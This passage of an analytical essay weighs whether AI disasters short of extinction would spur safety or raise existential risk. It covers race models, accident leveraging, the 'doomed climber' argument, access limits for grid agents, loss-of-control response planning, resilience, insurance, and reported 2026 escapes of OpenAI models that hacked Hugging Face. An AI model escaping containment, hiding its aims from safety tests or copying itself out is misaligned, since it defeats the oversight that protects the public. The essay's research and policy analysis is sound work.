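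This conclusion assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, leaving both sides with neither gain nor loss. Waiting is then better than leading if the chance of this is above 35% when misalignment costs $20 trillion, or above 14% when it costs $50 trillion. So if each side thinks the other might stop, greater fear does encourage restraint. Tan cites a RAND model with a similar result, in which cooperation is stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that the model describes choices made before the race begins.

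A warning shot can also lower people's estimate of *π*, the chance that AGI is aligned. This makes leading less attractive, because the leader is less likely to win anything. If that estimate fell from 80% to 30% in the original example, the expected prize would be $0.9 trillion, less than the cost of deploying. Finally, the loss may not be shared equally. A country whose own AI blacked out its grid would suffer far more than its rivals, and harm that falls mainly on the leader deters it in the same way as a penalty. The cancellation effect is therefore a serious objection for disasters that would harm everyone equally, but a much weaker one for most disasters that humanity would survive.

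### Accidents that could end AI development

Some people hope a disaster would do more than improve safety rules. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive the threat from AI. In one, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. They see three obstacles to such a ban: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, people want its benefits, and no one acting alone can stop the race to develop it.

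Accidents might help with the first obstacle by convincing people of the danger. They might also help with the third by giving rivals an obvious point to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused the accident.

Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of an AI accident that kills 5,000 people and a 2% chance that such an accident would lead to a ban. The chance of both is 0.4%. An accident that killed 100 million people might have only a 1% chance of happening but a 50% chance of leading to a ban if it happened, which gives 0.5%. Anyone who hopes that accidents will end AI development should therefore specify which accidents they mean.

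Cappelen and colleagues add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that there must be no easy way to correct the system. The regional blackout would probably meet the first requirement but not the second, because the utility could go back to human operators in its control room, and most people would think that enough. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that a near miss might be as persuasive as an actual disaster if people believed they had only just escaped something terrible.

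The two main precedents offered are the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, which ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which made it much harder to build nuclear reactors. Both are weaker than they look, because aeroplanes were already overtaking airships and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Passengers could also take an aeroplane or a ship instead, and utilities could burn coal, but it is much less clear what a company or an army would use in place of advanced AI. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima while China built dozens more. A ban on advanced AI that similarly left out one leading power would not stop the race.

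Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that many deadly technologies remain in use. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but governments haven't banned cars or the sources of air pollution. They also note that none of their precedents has lasted anywhere near the thousands of years they think a ban would need to last. That standard may be too demanding, since a pause of a decade or two could be enough if researchers used it to solve the alignment problem.

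The paper recommends *accident leveraging*, which means working to make an accident or near miss more likely to lead to a ban. Advocates would hold the whole industry responsible rather than blame a few bad companies. They could do this without wanting an accident. However, the paper also argues that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, which raises the separate question of whether an early disaster could be better than a later one.

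### Responses to the incidents of 2026

Before 2026, the public response to signs of danger from AI was, in Yudkowsky and Soares' words, "a collective shrug". The response to the Hugging Face hack was much stronger, even though the hack did little direct harm. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The company quarantined the main model involved, delayed training runs, tightened its alignment requirements, further restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring models' reasoning. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

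Governments reacted more slowly. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier AI that month, but the timing suggests the hack did not inspire the main ones. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act to 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. The House's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, but its sponsors had published a draft seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

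An event that harmed nobody may have had more influence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in American AI policy after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities in April. Trump administration officials who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months began to take them more seriously. A convincing demonstration can therefore bring about some of the policy change that people expect from a disaster.

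The earlier drafts may have helped, because legislators had a response ready when the hack became public. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. But by early December Congress had not enacted any of the main frontier AI bills, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

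Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the hack, but that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Booth quotes him as saying of the disclosure, "The law shouldn't give them a choice." CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature also advanced a plan around this time for independent organisations to verify AI safety, but that bill dates from 2025, so it was not introduced in response to the hack. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a clearer case of a government acting because of the hack.

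People also disagreed about what the hack meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth it was a wake-up call about both loss of control and security at AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, stressed that OpenAI had never truly sealed off the test environment. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If experts can interpret a well-documented incident so differently, people could easily interpret a poorly documented disaster as support for whatever they already believed.

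The competitive pressure in Tan's model was also visible. When OpenAI announced a brief pause in training, Anthropic did not respond, and Jackson and Ford criticised it for that. The pause is some evidence against the strongest version of the model, since a leading company slowed down without a new law forcing it to. But a company sacrifices little by pausing briefly, so the pause is weak evidence about whether one would give up a year's lead.

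OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent the escape of 20 September, which came less than four weeks after the company published its response to the hack.

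## Whether an early small disaster could be better than a later large one

Preventing a small disaster might do harm if that disaster would have led people to prevent a larger one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a case in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and a stronger system later gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban. Two of the three had already made a more general argument with Josh Dever.

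### The doomed climber

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes a hypothetical rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because the chalk can't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, and the higher fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

In the argument, the climb is AI development, the height is the power of AI systems, and the chalk is a safety measure. The simplest version treats every step as certain. A fuller version allows for uncertainty about how much harm each failure would do, and has four premises:

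1. Sooner or later, AI will fail badly.
2. The stronger AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome people should expect.
3. With safety measures, AI will on average be stronger when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make the outcome worse.

The three philosophers' argument concludes that people should not adopt the safety measures. They present it as a puzzle. The conclusion is very hard to believe, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as cleaning scalpels, since a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous later. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, which excludes the regional blackout with its 5,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work.

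Suppose that without a particular safeguard, AI will kill 20,000 people in three years. With the safeguard, the first failure will come in eight years and kill two million. If each outcome is certain, adopting the safeguard results in 1.98 million more deaths.

### Whether failure is certain

The safeguard looks better if it might prevent the failure altogether. But in this example, the chance of that would have to be above 99% to reduce the expected damage, because the later failure is 100 times worse. If the later failure were only twice as bad, a chance above 50% would be enough. Doubt about whether AI will fail therefore defeats the argument only if safety improves faster than the potential damage grows.

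Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give three reasons to doubt that AI safeguards will always hold. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator or an off switch. Near-perfect safety takes great precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if people use AI to improve safety, the danger will sometimes outpace those improvements, and the resulting failure does more harm the later it happens.

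Fallible parts can still make up a reliable system. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a million. Real safeguards often share a weakness. For example, the same outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Safeguards are still worth having, but shared weaknesses are a reason to make them more independent. Flying has become about 40 times safer since the 1970s, even though airliners have grown larger. Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI, because the number of seats limits how many passengers one crash can kill, and AI disasters may have no such limit.

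### Whether safety measures make the first failure worse

A delay gives researchers time to learn how to align AI and to build defences, perhaps with AI's help. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that a failure by a stronger system could still be worse on average. That is plausible if defences barely improve, but they might improve a lot. If the extra five years in the example led to containment methods that cut the later death toll from two million to 10,000, the safeguard would save lives even though AI was stronger when it failed.

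There may also be a limit to how bad a failure can be. Once AI is strong enough to kill everyone, delaying the failure further adds little to the death toll and gives people more years of life. The three philosophers accept that their argument would not apply beyond such a limit, but suggest that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people indefinitely.

Many safety measures don't delay the first failure. Backup generators in hospitals would reduce the deaths in a blackout without making the grid agents any less likely to cause one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't object to ordinary measures of this kind unless the measures speed up AI development. They also consider fixing handles to the rock face, which would help the climber climb and give her something to grab as she fell. They concede that this might be worth doing even though she would fall from higher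 up.

They worry, however, that limiting damage could spread out the timing of failures. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage. A failure equally likely to come in year two or year eight does an average of (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units. But they don't explain why limiting damage, for example with hospital generators, would spread out the timing.

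In a forum discussion of the argument, one commenter objected that it overlooks pausing or halting AI, which they called the central measure that safety advocates propose. The objection is correct, because a pause would keep AI at a stage where failures do less damage. The argument therefore applies only to measures that make AI reliable enough for people to keep building stronger versions. The best example may be training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that such techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success.

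Toby Ord thinks it is fairly unusual for safety work to encourage so much risk-taking that it does more harm than good. The extra risk-taking normally cancels only part of the protection, unless something looks far safer than it is. An AI system that passed every safety test by hiding its aims would be an exception.

### What happens after the first failure

An early AI disaster might leave the technology as powerful as before, in which case worse failures would still follow.

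Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the terrorist's first attack will then be the deadlier one on the town. They reply that AI could be different, because an early disaster might make later ones less likely, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings the worst disaster forward. They accept that the right choice in such cases is complicated.

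They also claim that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for a series of climbs. Whether it does depends on how each failure affects the next climb. Suppose AI fails every two years without a safeguard and every five years with one. The table gives the total deaths over ten years, where *n* is the number of years since development began or last restarted.

| Deaths per failure | Does each failure force development to start again? | Total without safeguard | Total with safeguard |
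|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × *n* | No | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 10,000 × *n* | Yes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 × *n*² | No | 2.2 million | 1.25 million |
| 10,000 × *n*² | Yes | 200,000 | 500,000 |

Going without the safeguard saves lives only in the last row, where every failure sends developers back to the beginning and damage grows faster than linearly with time. A disaster wouldn't erase what researchers know, so it would set them back that far only if people chose to stop or drastically slow development. The climber argument therefore depends on how well warning shots work, and the historical evidence on that is mixed.

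### From 10% to 9%, or to 11%

Suppose the regional blackout kills 5,000 people at a time when there is a 10% chance that a later AI system will kill everyone. If the blackout leads to effective safeguards, that chance might fall to 9%. With eight billion people alive, the one-point fall would save 80 million lives on average, 16,000 times as many as the blackout took. If the blackout instead raises the chance to 11%, it adds 80 million expected deaths to the original 5,000.

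Anyone who ranks existential risk first would judge the blackout good or bad overall by whether it raised or lowered that risk. Someone who applied Bostrom's maxipok rule strictly would have to welcome a blackout that lowered the risk to 9%, and would have reason not to prevent it even if prevention required no resources.

People who care only about those alive today would reach the same verdict in this example. For them, the blackout's deaths outweigh its effect on extinction risk only if it changes that risk by less than about one in 1.6 million. They would reach a different verdict about a pandemic that killed 800 million people, because a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk would save only a tenth as many lives as the pandemic took.

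A forecaster who doesn't know whether the blackout would raise or lower the risk needs to average the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 60% chance that the risk falls to 9% and a 40% chance that it rises to 11% give an average of 9.8%, a slight improvement. But if the risk could rise to 12% instead of 11%, the average is 10.2%, so the blackout would raise the risk on average even though it would be more likely to lower it.

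There are also less harmful ways to get from 10% to 9%. In the story, the safety technology has just stopped an AI system from destroying the city. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban, so people could save the city and publish the evidence.

### How a disaster could raise existential risk

An *existential risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers ask how much illness of every kind would disappear if nobody smoked. He roughly estimates that as much as a tenth of existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war this century. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, which may be more than all natural risks combined.

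The blackout would be a risk factor if it raised the risk from 10% to 11%. It could do that by starting a conflict, for example if the government wrongly blamed a foreign power and retaliated. The government might also conclude that only stronger AI could protect the grid, and speed up the race to build it. Even without either, a state that had used up money and public trust in one crisis would be less able to handle the next.

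*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* compares this loss of capacity to what happens in a city where organised criminals corrupt the police and frighten witnesses, so that every success makes them harder to stop. Suppose a country faces two AI failures, each with a 10% chance of getting out of hand. The chance that both do so is 1% if they are independent, but 3% if losing control of the first raises the chance for the second to 30%.

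*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how several harms caused by AI could combine to bring about an existential catastrophe. These harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, and accidents that shut down power grids and hospitals. In the model, they do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales assumes that humans and their institutions still hold power, so the catastrophe doesn't require AI to seize it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly describes an "accumulative" risk that builds up through smaller, connected disruptions. Bales claims only that the polycrisis model is plausible enough to explore further, and doesn't show that a typical disaster would raise existential risk.

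An early disaster could also undermine the response that would make it useful as a warning. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment caused by AI could provoke an authoritarian backlash and increase tension between countries, which would make a global ban harder to agree on. A deadly AI accident could plausibly do the same, even if it convinced every government that AI is dangerous.

### Collapse and recovery

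Some survivable disasters would be large enough to threaten civilisation. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez judged that humanity would probably survive even the loss of 99.99% of its population. Rodriguez's best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people remained.

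Leftover food and other goods could keep survivors alive for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so a single drought would not reach them all. If eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000.

The calculation assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the others. This might be false after a loss of control, because a hostile AI system that was still running could attack them all. If it had even a 5% chance of destroying every group, the figure of one in 3,000 would hardly matter. Rodriguez's estimates also exclude permanent stagnation, dystopia and a second catastrophe, so they cover only part of the existential risk from a collapse.

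The researcher Haydn Belfield also thinks that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are unlikely but can't be ruled out. In a comment on Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Belfield argued that it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. The video adds that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise again if easily accessible coal had run out by then.

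A world that recovered from a collapse under a harsher government might handle advanced AI even less safely the second time. But the collapse could also delay AI by centuries, and the survivors might remember what had gone wrong. Even a collapse would therefore have an uncertain effect on existential risk, though only someone who gave very little weight to people alive today could think the delay worth billions of deaths.

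Larger disasters probably do more damage to institutions. A near miss does them little direct harm, a two-week blackout strains them, and a collapse destroys them. But larger disasters are also more likely to lead to a ban, so there may be some size at which a disaster would reduce existential risk the most. Nobody knows what that size is or could reliably limit a disaster to it.

### Expecting, preparing for and allowing a disaster

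Suppose an engineer at the utility thinks the grid agents will probably cause a deadly blackout within five years. This is only a forecast, though it gives the engineer a duty to warn people. The engineer could also prepare to learn from the blackout by keeping secure records of what the agents do and helping legislators draft a law in advance. It would be quite different to find the fault that would cause the blackout and leave it unrepaired, in the hope that 5,000 deaths would shock the public into action.

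In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that accident leveraging means preparing for accidents, not causing or allowing them. They accept that everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In their stricter sense, people most clearly allow an accident when they have a normal responsibility to help and know that they could have prevented it. This distinction is sensible, since an engineer who ignores a power grid fault wrongs the victims of the resulting blackout, while a researcher who studies deception in AI instead of power grids does not.

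One suggestion in their original paper doesn't fit this distinction so well. The paper says that supporters of leveraging may have reason to favour making AI companies liable after an accident over requiring a licence before release, and notes that liability is less likely to prevent accidents. A legislator could reasonably prefer liability for other reasons, such as lower costs, but one who chose it *because* it would let more accidents happen would be failing in a duty to protect the public. Not knowing which accidents would result would be no excuse, just as a factory owner who disconnects the smoke alarms isn't excused by not knowing which fire they would have detected.

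Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for a goal that people might never achieve and might not have needed. The climber example hides this problem because the woman who breaks a few bones is also the one whose life is saved. In the blackout, the engineer would be using people's deaths to influence everyone else, although those who die gain nothing from later safeguards and nobody asked for their consent.

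Under the climber argument's last premise, only an action's expected results determine whether it is right, which rules out this objection. Many people reject that view. They think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Leaving a fault alone is not the same as killing, but an engineer whose job is to repair it is not a bystander.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could reply that saving the 5,000 would be a terrible mistake if their deaths would cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. This reply is strong in the story of the city because we know how it ends, but the engineer doesn't. The blackout might kill ten times as many people as expected, raise the risk of extinction or change nothing. Repairing the fault and publicising it would save the victims and still give a warning, so even a consequentialist has good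 reason to choose that.

Allowing accidents could also defeat its own purpose. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would not be very convincing when they cited it as a reason for a ban. They consider a similar plan for exploiting job losses, in which some activists speed up automation while others organise the backlash, and question whether such coordination could stay secret. If the public learned that campaigners for a ban had let 5,000 people die, it would probably turn against the campaigners.

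## What intermediate scenarios change in the choice of safety work

Repairing a fault in a utility's AI agents protects its customers, whether or not it affects the risk of extinction. Governments and foundations have a harder choice because they can't fund every kind of safety work. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that prevention still comes first for anyone trying to reduce existential risk. But some failures will happen anyway, and Mengesha argues that this changes where extra effort achieves most. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures, so few people have worked out how to respond to one.

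One can sort the options by asking what each would do in the regional blackout that kills 5,000 people and in a takeover, where a far more capable AI system gains permanent control of the world.

| Kind of work | Effect on the blackout | Effect on a takeover | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safeguards | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Limits on what AI agents can reach, tests for deception, incident reports |
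| Damage limitation | Saves lives and shortens it | Little, if the AI can defeat any response | Emergency plans, backup power, manual controls |
| Takeover prevention | Little | Could prevent it | A halt to superintelligence, alignment methods that must work the first time |

The boundaries are blurred. For example, an emergency plan might help people catch an escaped AI system while it is still weak enough to remove, and so prevent a takeover.

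### Limiting what an AI agent can reach

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore propose controlling three things that people already understand. The *deployment context* is where an AI system works and what job it does there. *Affordances* are the tools and connections it has, and *permissions* are what it may do with them. In their example, they would remove an email assistant's internet access, which it doesn't need for replying to messages, and let it archive emails but not delete them.

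A utility could apply the same checklist to its grid agents. It would first decide whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction would do severe harm and that the system is complex and fast enough for failures to spread before anyone reacted. A power grid meets both conditions. The utility would then assume that the agents will at some point malfunction or pursue the wrong aim, and list the plausible ways they could fail. It would also trace how each failure could affect other systems. For example, a blackout can stop water pumps and the phone masts that repair crews rely on. If the remaining risks outweighed the benefits, the utility should not use the agents. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

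Next, the utility would ask whether the agents' job requires each affordance and permission, and what else each would let the agents do. Suppose their job is to predict demand and keep supply in balance with it.

| Proposed access | Does the job require it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the grid's sensors | Yes | Allow, but give operators a second, separate set of sensors |
| Browsing the internet for weather forecasts | No | Send the forecasts in through a one-way feed |
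| Changing the output of power stations | Yes | Allow within fixed limits |
| Opening circuit breakers | Sometimes | Let the agents propose and an operator approve |
| Managing operators' accounts | No | Refuse, because the agents could lock operators out |
| Editing their own software or the backups | No | Refuse |

Waiting for approval would slow the agents down, and some faults spread within seconds. But grids already have protective relays, simple devices that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, so the agents don't need that authority. Stix and colleagues also warn that a capable system might talk staff into giving it more access. The utility could have a separate team that never deals with the agents decide on any such request. The utility should repeat the whole review whenever it installs a new model.

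These limits would help whether the agents were misaligned or malfunctioning. Misaligned agents could not lock anyone out. If a corrupted sensor led agents to propose opening the wrong breakers, an operator could refuse, but an operator looking at the same false reading would probably agree. The second set of sensors therefore matters as much as the approval step. The limits also make a takeover harder, because an AI system can't seize power without access to computers, money, weapons or people. Stix and colleagues also count AI research as a high-stakes context. Limits there probably matter most for existential risk, since a misaligned system that helped to build its successors could pass on its aims.

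Stix and colleagues don't expect the limits to last. Companies will want to give more capable systems more access, and the systems may find ways around the restrictions. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions, they think people would be highly unlikely to stay in that state without eventually losing control. This is too pessimistic if people keep improving their safeguards. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years and 95% over 300. If people instead halved that 1% risk every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

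Regulators could also require stronger safeguards as a system's access grows. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows this idea from banking, where banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. The proposal covers AI systems that companies use internally, and it estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. A model that only answers researchers' questions might have an autonomy of 0.1 and a reach of 0.2, for a score of 0.02*C*. If the company then lets it run experiments across its data centres, autonomy might rise to 0.6 and reach to 0.5, making the score 0.3*C*. That is 15 times as high, although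 the model is the same. A higher score would bring tighter isolation, more audits and slower deployment.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a completely sealed-off model would score zero however capable it was. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach for very capable models. The escapes of OpenAI's models in July and September 2026 support this, because in both cases a model had more reach than the company believed.

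### Planning for the hours after control is lost

Somani and colleagues found in a July 2025 RAND report that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, responders could lose the first few hours of the blackout. The utility might treat the lockout as a computer fault, the AI company might not hear about it until morning, and hospitals might not learn that they needed two weeks' worth of fuel.

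Their recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment:

- To detect a loss of control, governments and developers should agree on what counts as one and what the warning signs are. Researchers should develop standard tests, and governments should share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.
- To escalate it, developers should decide in advance who must be told and rehearse the procedure regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, and should protect employees who raise the alarm.
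- To contain it, developers should prepare fast and flexible measures and support research on better ones. Governments should help to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

Some of these, such as better tests and protected weights, are shared safeguards because they also make a takeover less likely. The containment measures are mostly damage limitation. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A system capable of a takeover would presumably try to gain such control undetected.

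Governments have begun to prepare. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Players acted as senior national security officials and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its existing crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI.

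Separate plans can still clash. A cloud company might plan to shut down the data centre where the grid agents run, while the utility plans to use it for backup controls. Mengesha proposes a registry to find such conflicts in advance. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do and what would trigger it. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Current company policies have no explicit trigger for that case.

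Companies have reasons to resist such a scheme. They would bear most of the cost while everyone shared the benefit, and a published trigger would limit their managers' freedom to decide in a crisis. Uncertainty about others' plans makes them more reluctant. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

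### Keeping services running

Utilities and hospitals can also prepare for a blackout without knowing what will cause it. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility that had replaced those engineers with AI agents could not do that. Utilities could keep enough trained staff to run the grid manually and store spare transformers, which can take more than a year to build. Gruetzemacher treats such resilience as one half of incident management and the response itself as the other.

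Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they make resilience the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. The usual alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in a few trusted hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint and fails if one company's model leaks. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so a hospital's backup generator, for example, still works after a leak.

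They also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience requires many agencies to make a great deal of ordinary policy, which the US federal government does badly, and intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large. They expect governments that neglect resilience now to have to take extraordinary measures later, which will cost more and work less well.

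Their case is convincing for the blackout but much weaker for a takeover by an AI that could defeat many defences at once. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several claims behind their case, including that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. If either claim is wrong, generators and manual controls would only delay a takeover. A thousand hospitals would also gain little from separate security systems if they all ran on the same AI model.

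Resilience may also help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, argues that most thinking about AI focuses on two extremes, abundance and extinction. Jackson expects frequent accidents between these extremes, each well short of a national catastrophe. Together, these accidents could cancel out much of the economic gain from AI. The country that gains most after subtracting these losses might not be the first to build advanced AI.

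Suppose two countries can each earn $100 billion a year from advanced AI. The first starts now but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. The second starts two years later and loses only $20 billion a year. After eight years both have gained $480 billion, and from then on the second is ahead. This gives even a government that cares only about winning the race a reason to pay for resilience. The incentive is strongest for measures that protect whoever buys them, such as spare transformers, and weaker for shared emergency protocols, which also protect rivals.

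### Work for a failure nobody can correct

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The essay Keep the Future Human gives one reason for such a halt, arguing that people would certainly not control superintelligence and that this would mean "the end of a human-run world".

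A halt would do little to prevent the blackout, because the grid agents could open the wrong breakers without being superintelligent. It might prevent larger disasters that humanity would survive, since stronger AI systems could do more damage. But it would cost so much that the case for it depends mainly on the risk of extinction. Suppose a ten-year halt cost Americans $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, or $10 trillion. If the deaths of all living Americans are counted as a loss of $4,830 trillion, as in the earlier cost-benefit comparison, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is more than half of the 0.38% chance that superforecasters gave to extinction from AI by 2100, but only 7% of the AI specialists' estimate of 3%. People who disagree about a halt may therefore disagree mostly about the size of the risk.

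Some critics think a halt is unnecessary because people would have several later chances to intervene, such as refusing to give an AI system weapons or switching it off. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the chances that come after superintelligence exists unpromising, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would probably find ways around them. Deciding not to build it avoids that problem, but governments would have to enforce the decision on every company and country able to build it.

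Swoboda and colleagues also say that if superintelligence does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. This is a serious difficulty for alignment research because developers usually align a model by trial and error, retraining it when it misbehaves. That method can work after a blackout, because engineers survive to study the agents involved, but not if the first failure leaves no one able to correct the model.

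Some researchers are therefore looking for methods that could justify confidence beforehand. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of unacceptable outcomes, and a program that checks whether the AI's actions could lead to them. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without having goals, and could warn people about the plans of AI systems that have them. Both ideas are at an early stage. A proof of safety is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses, and nobody has a mathematical model of everything a superintelligence might do.

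A power grid is far easier to model than the world, so engineers might usefully try proof-based safety methods there first. That would give research on AI takeovers a practical use, but the test would be limited because AI agents controlling a grid don't usually search for flaws in the proof.

### What an insurer can price

If an AI accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, an insurer can charge $10 million a year plus its expenses and a profit. It can use past events such as the NotPetya attack to estimate the loss. It can sell many policies, so that premiums from customers who have no accident pay the claims of those who do. With 100 independent policies, it would expect one claim a year, and the chance of more than five would be below one in 1,000.

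AI makes this harder because customers' losses may not be independent. If all 100 customers relied on the same model, the insurer might receive no claims for decades and then 100 at once, totaling $100 billion. It would need far more capital, or would have to limit how many users of one model it covered.

Insurers have no financial reason to include extinction in their prices, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one, and any insurer that charged for it would lose customers to cheaper rivals. A similar problem arises well short of extinction, once damages exceed what an insurer can pay. An insurer with $20 billion loses $20 billion whether an accident costs that much or kills a billion people, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two. Insurance therefore works best against disasters at the lower end of the intermediate range.

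*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes accidents less common instead of merely paying for them. Insurance can make customers careless because someone else will pay, a problem known as *moral hazard*. But an insurer can also act as a private regulator by inspecting its customers, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover reckless ones and funding safety research.

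Mandatory insurance is most likely to make companies safer when they would otherwise be careless. Consider a developer worth $200 million whose product has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $2 million. It would refuse to spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk completely. If the law made it buy full insurance, it would buy the safeguard, which would save it at least $10 million a year in premiums. This works only if the insurer checks for the safeguard, because if everyone paid the same premium, the developer would have no reason to buy the safeguard.

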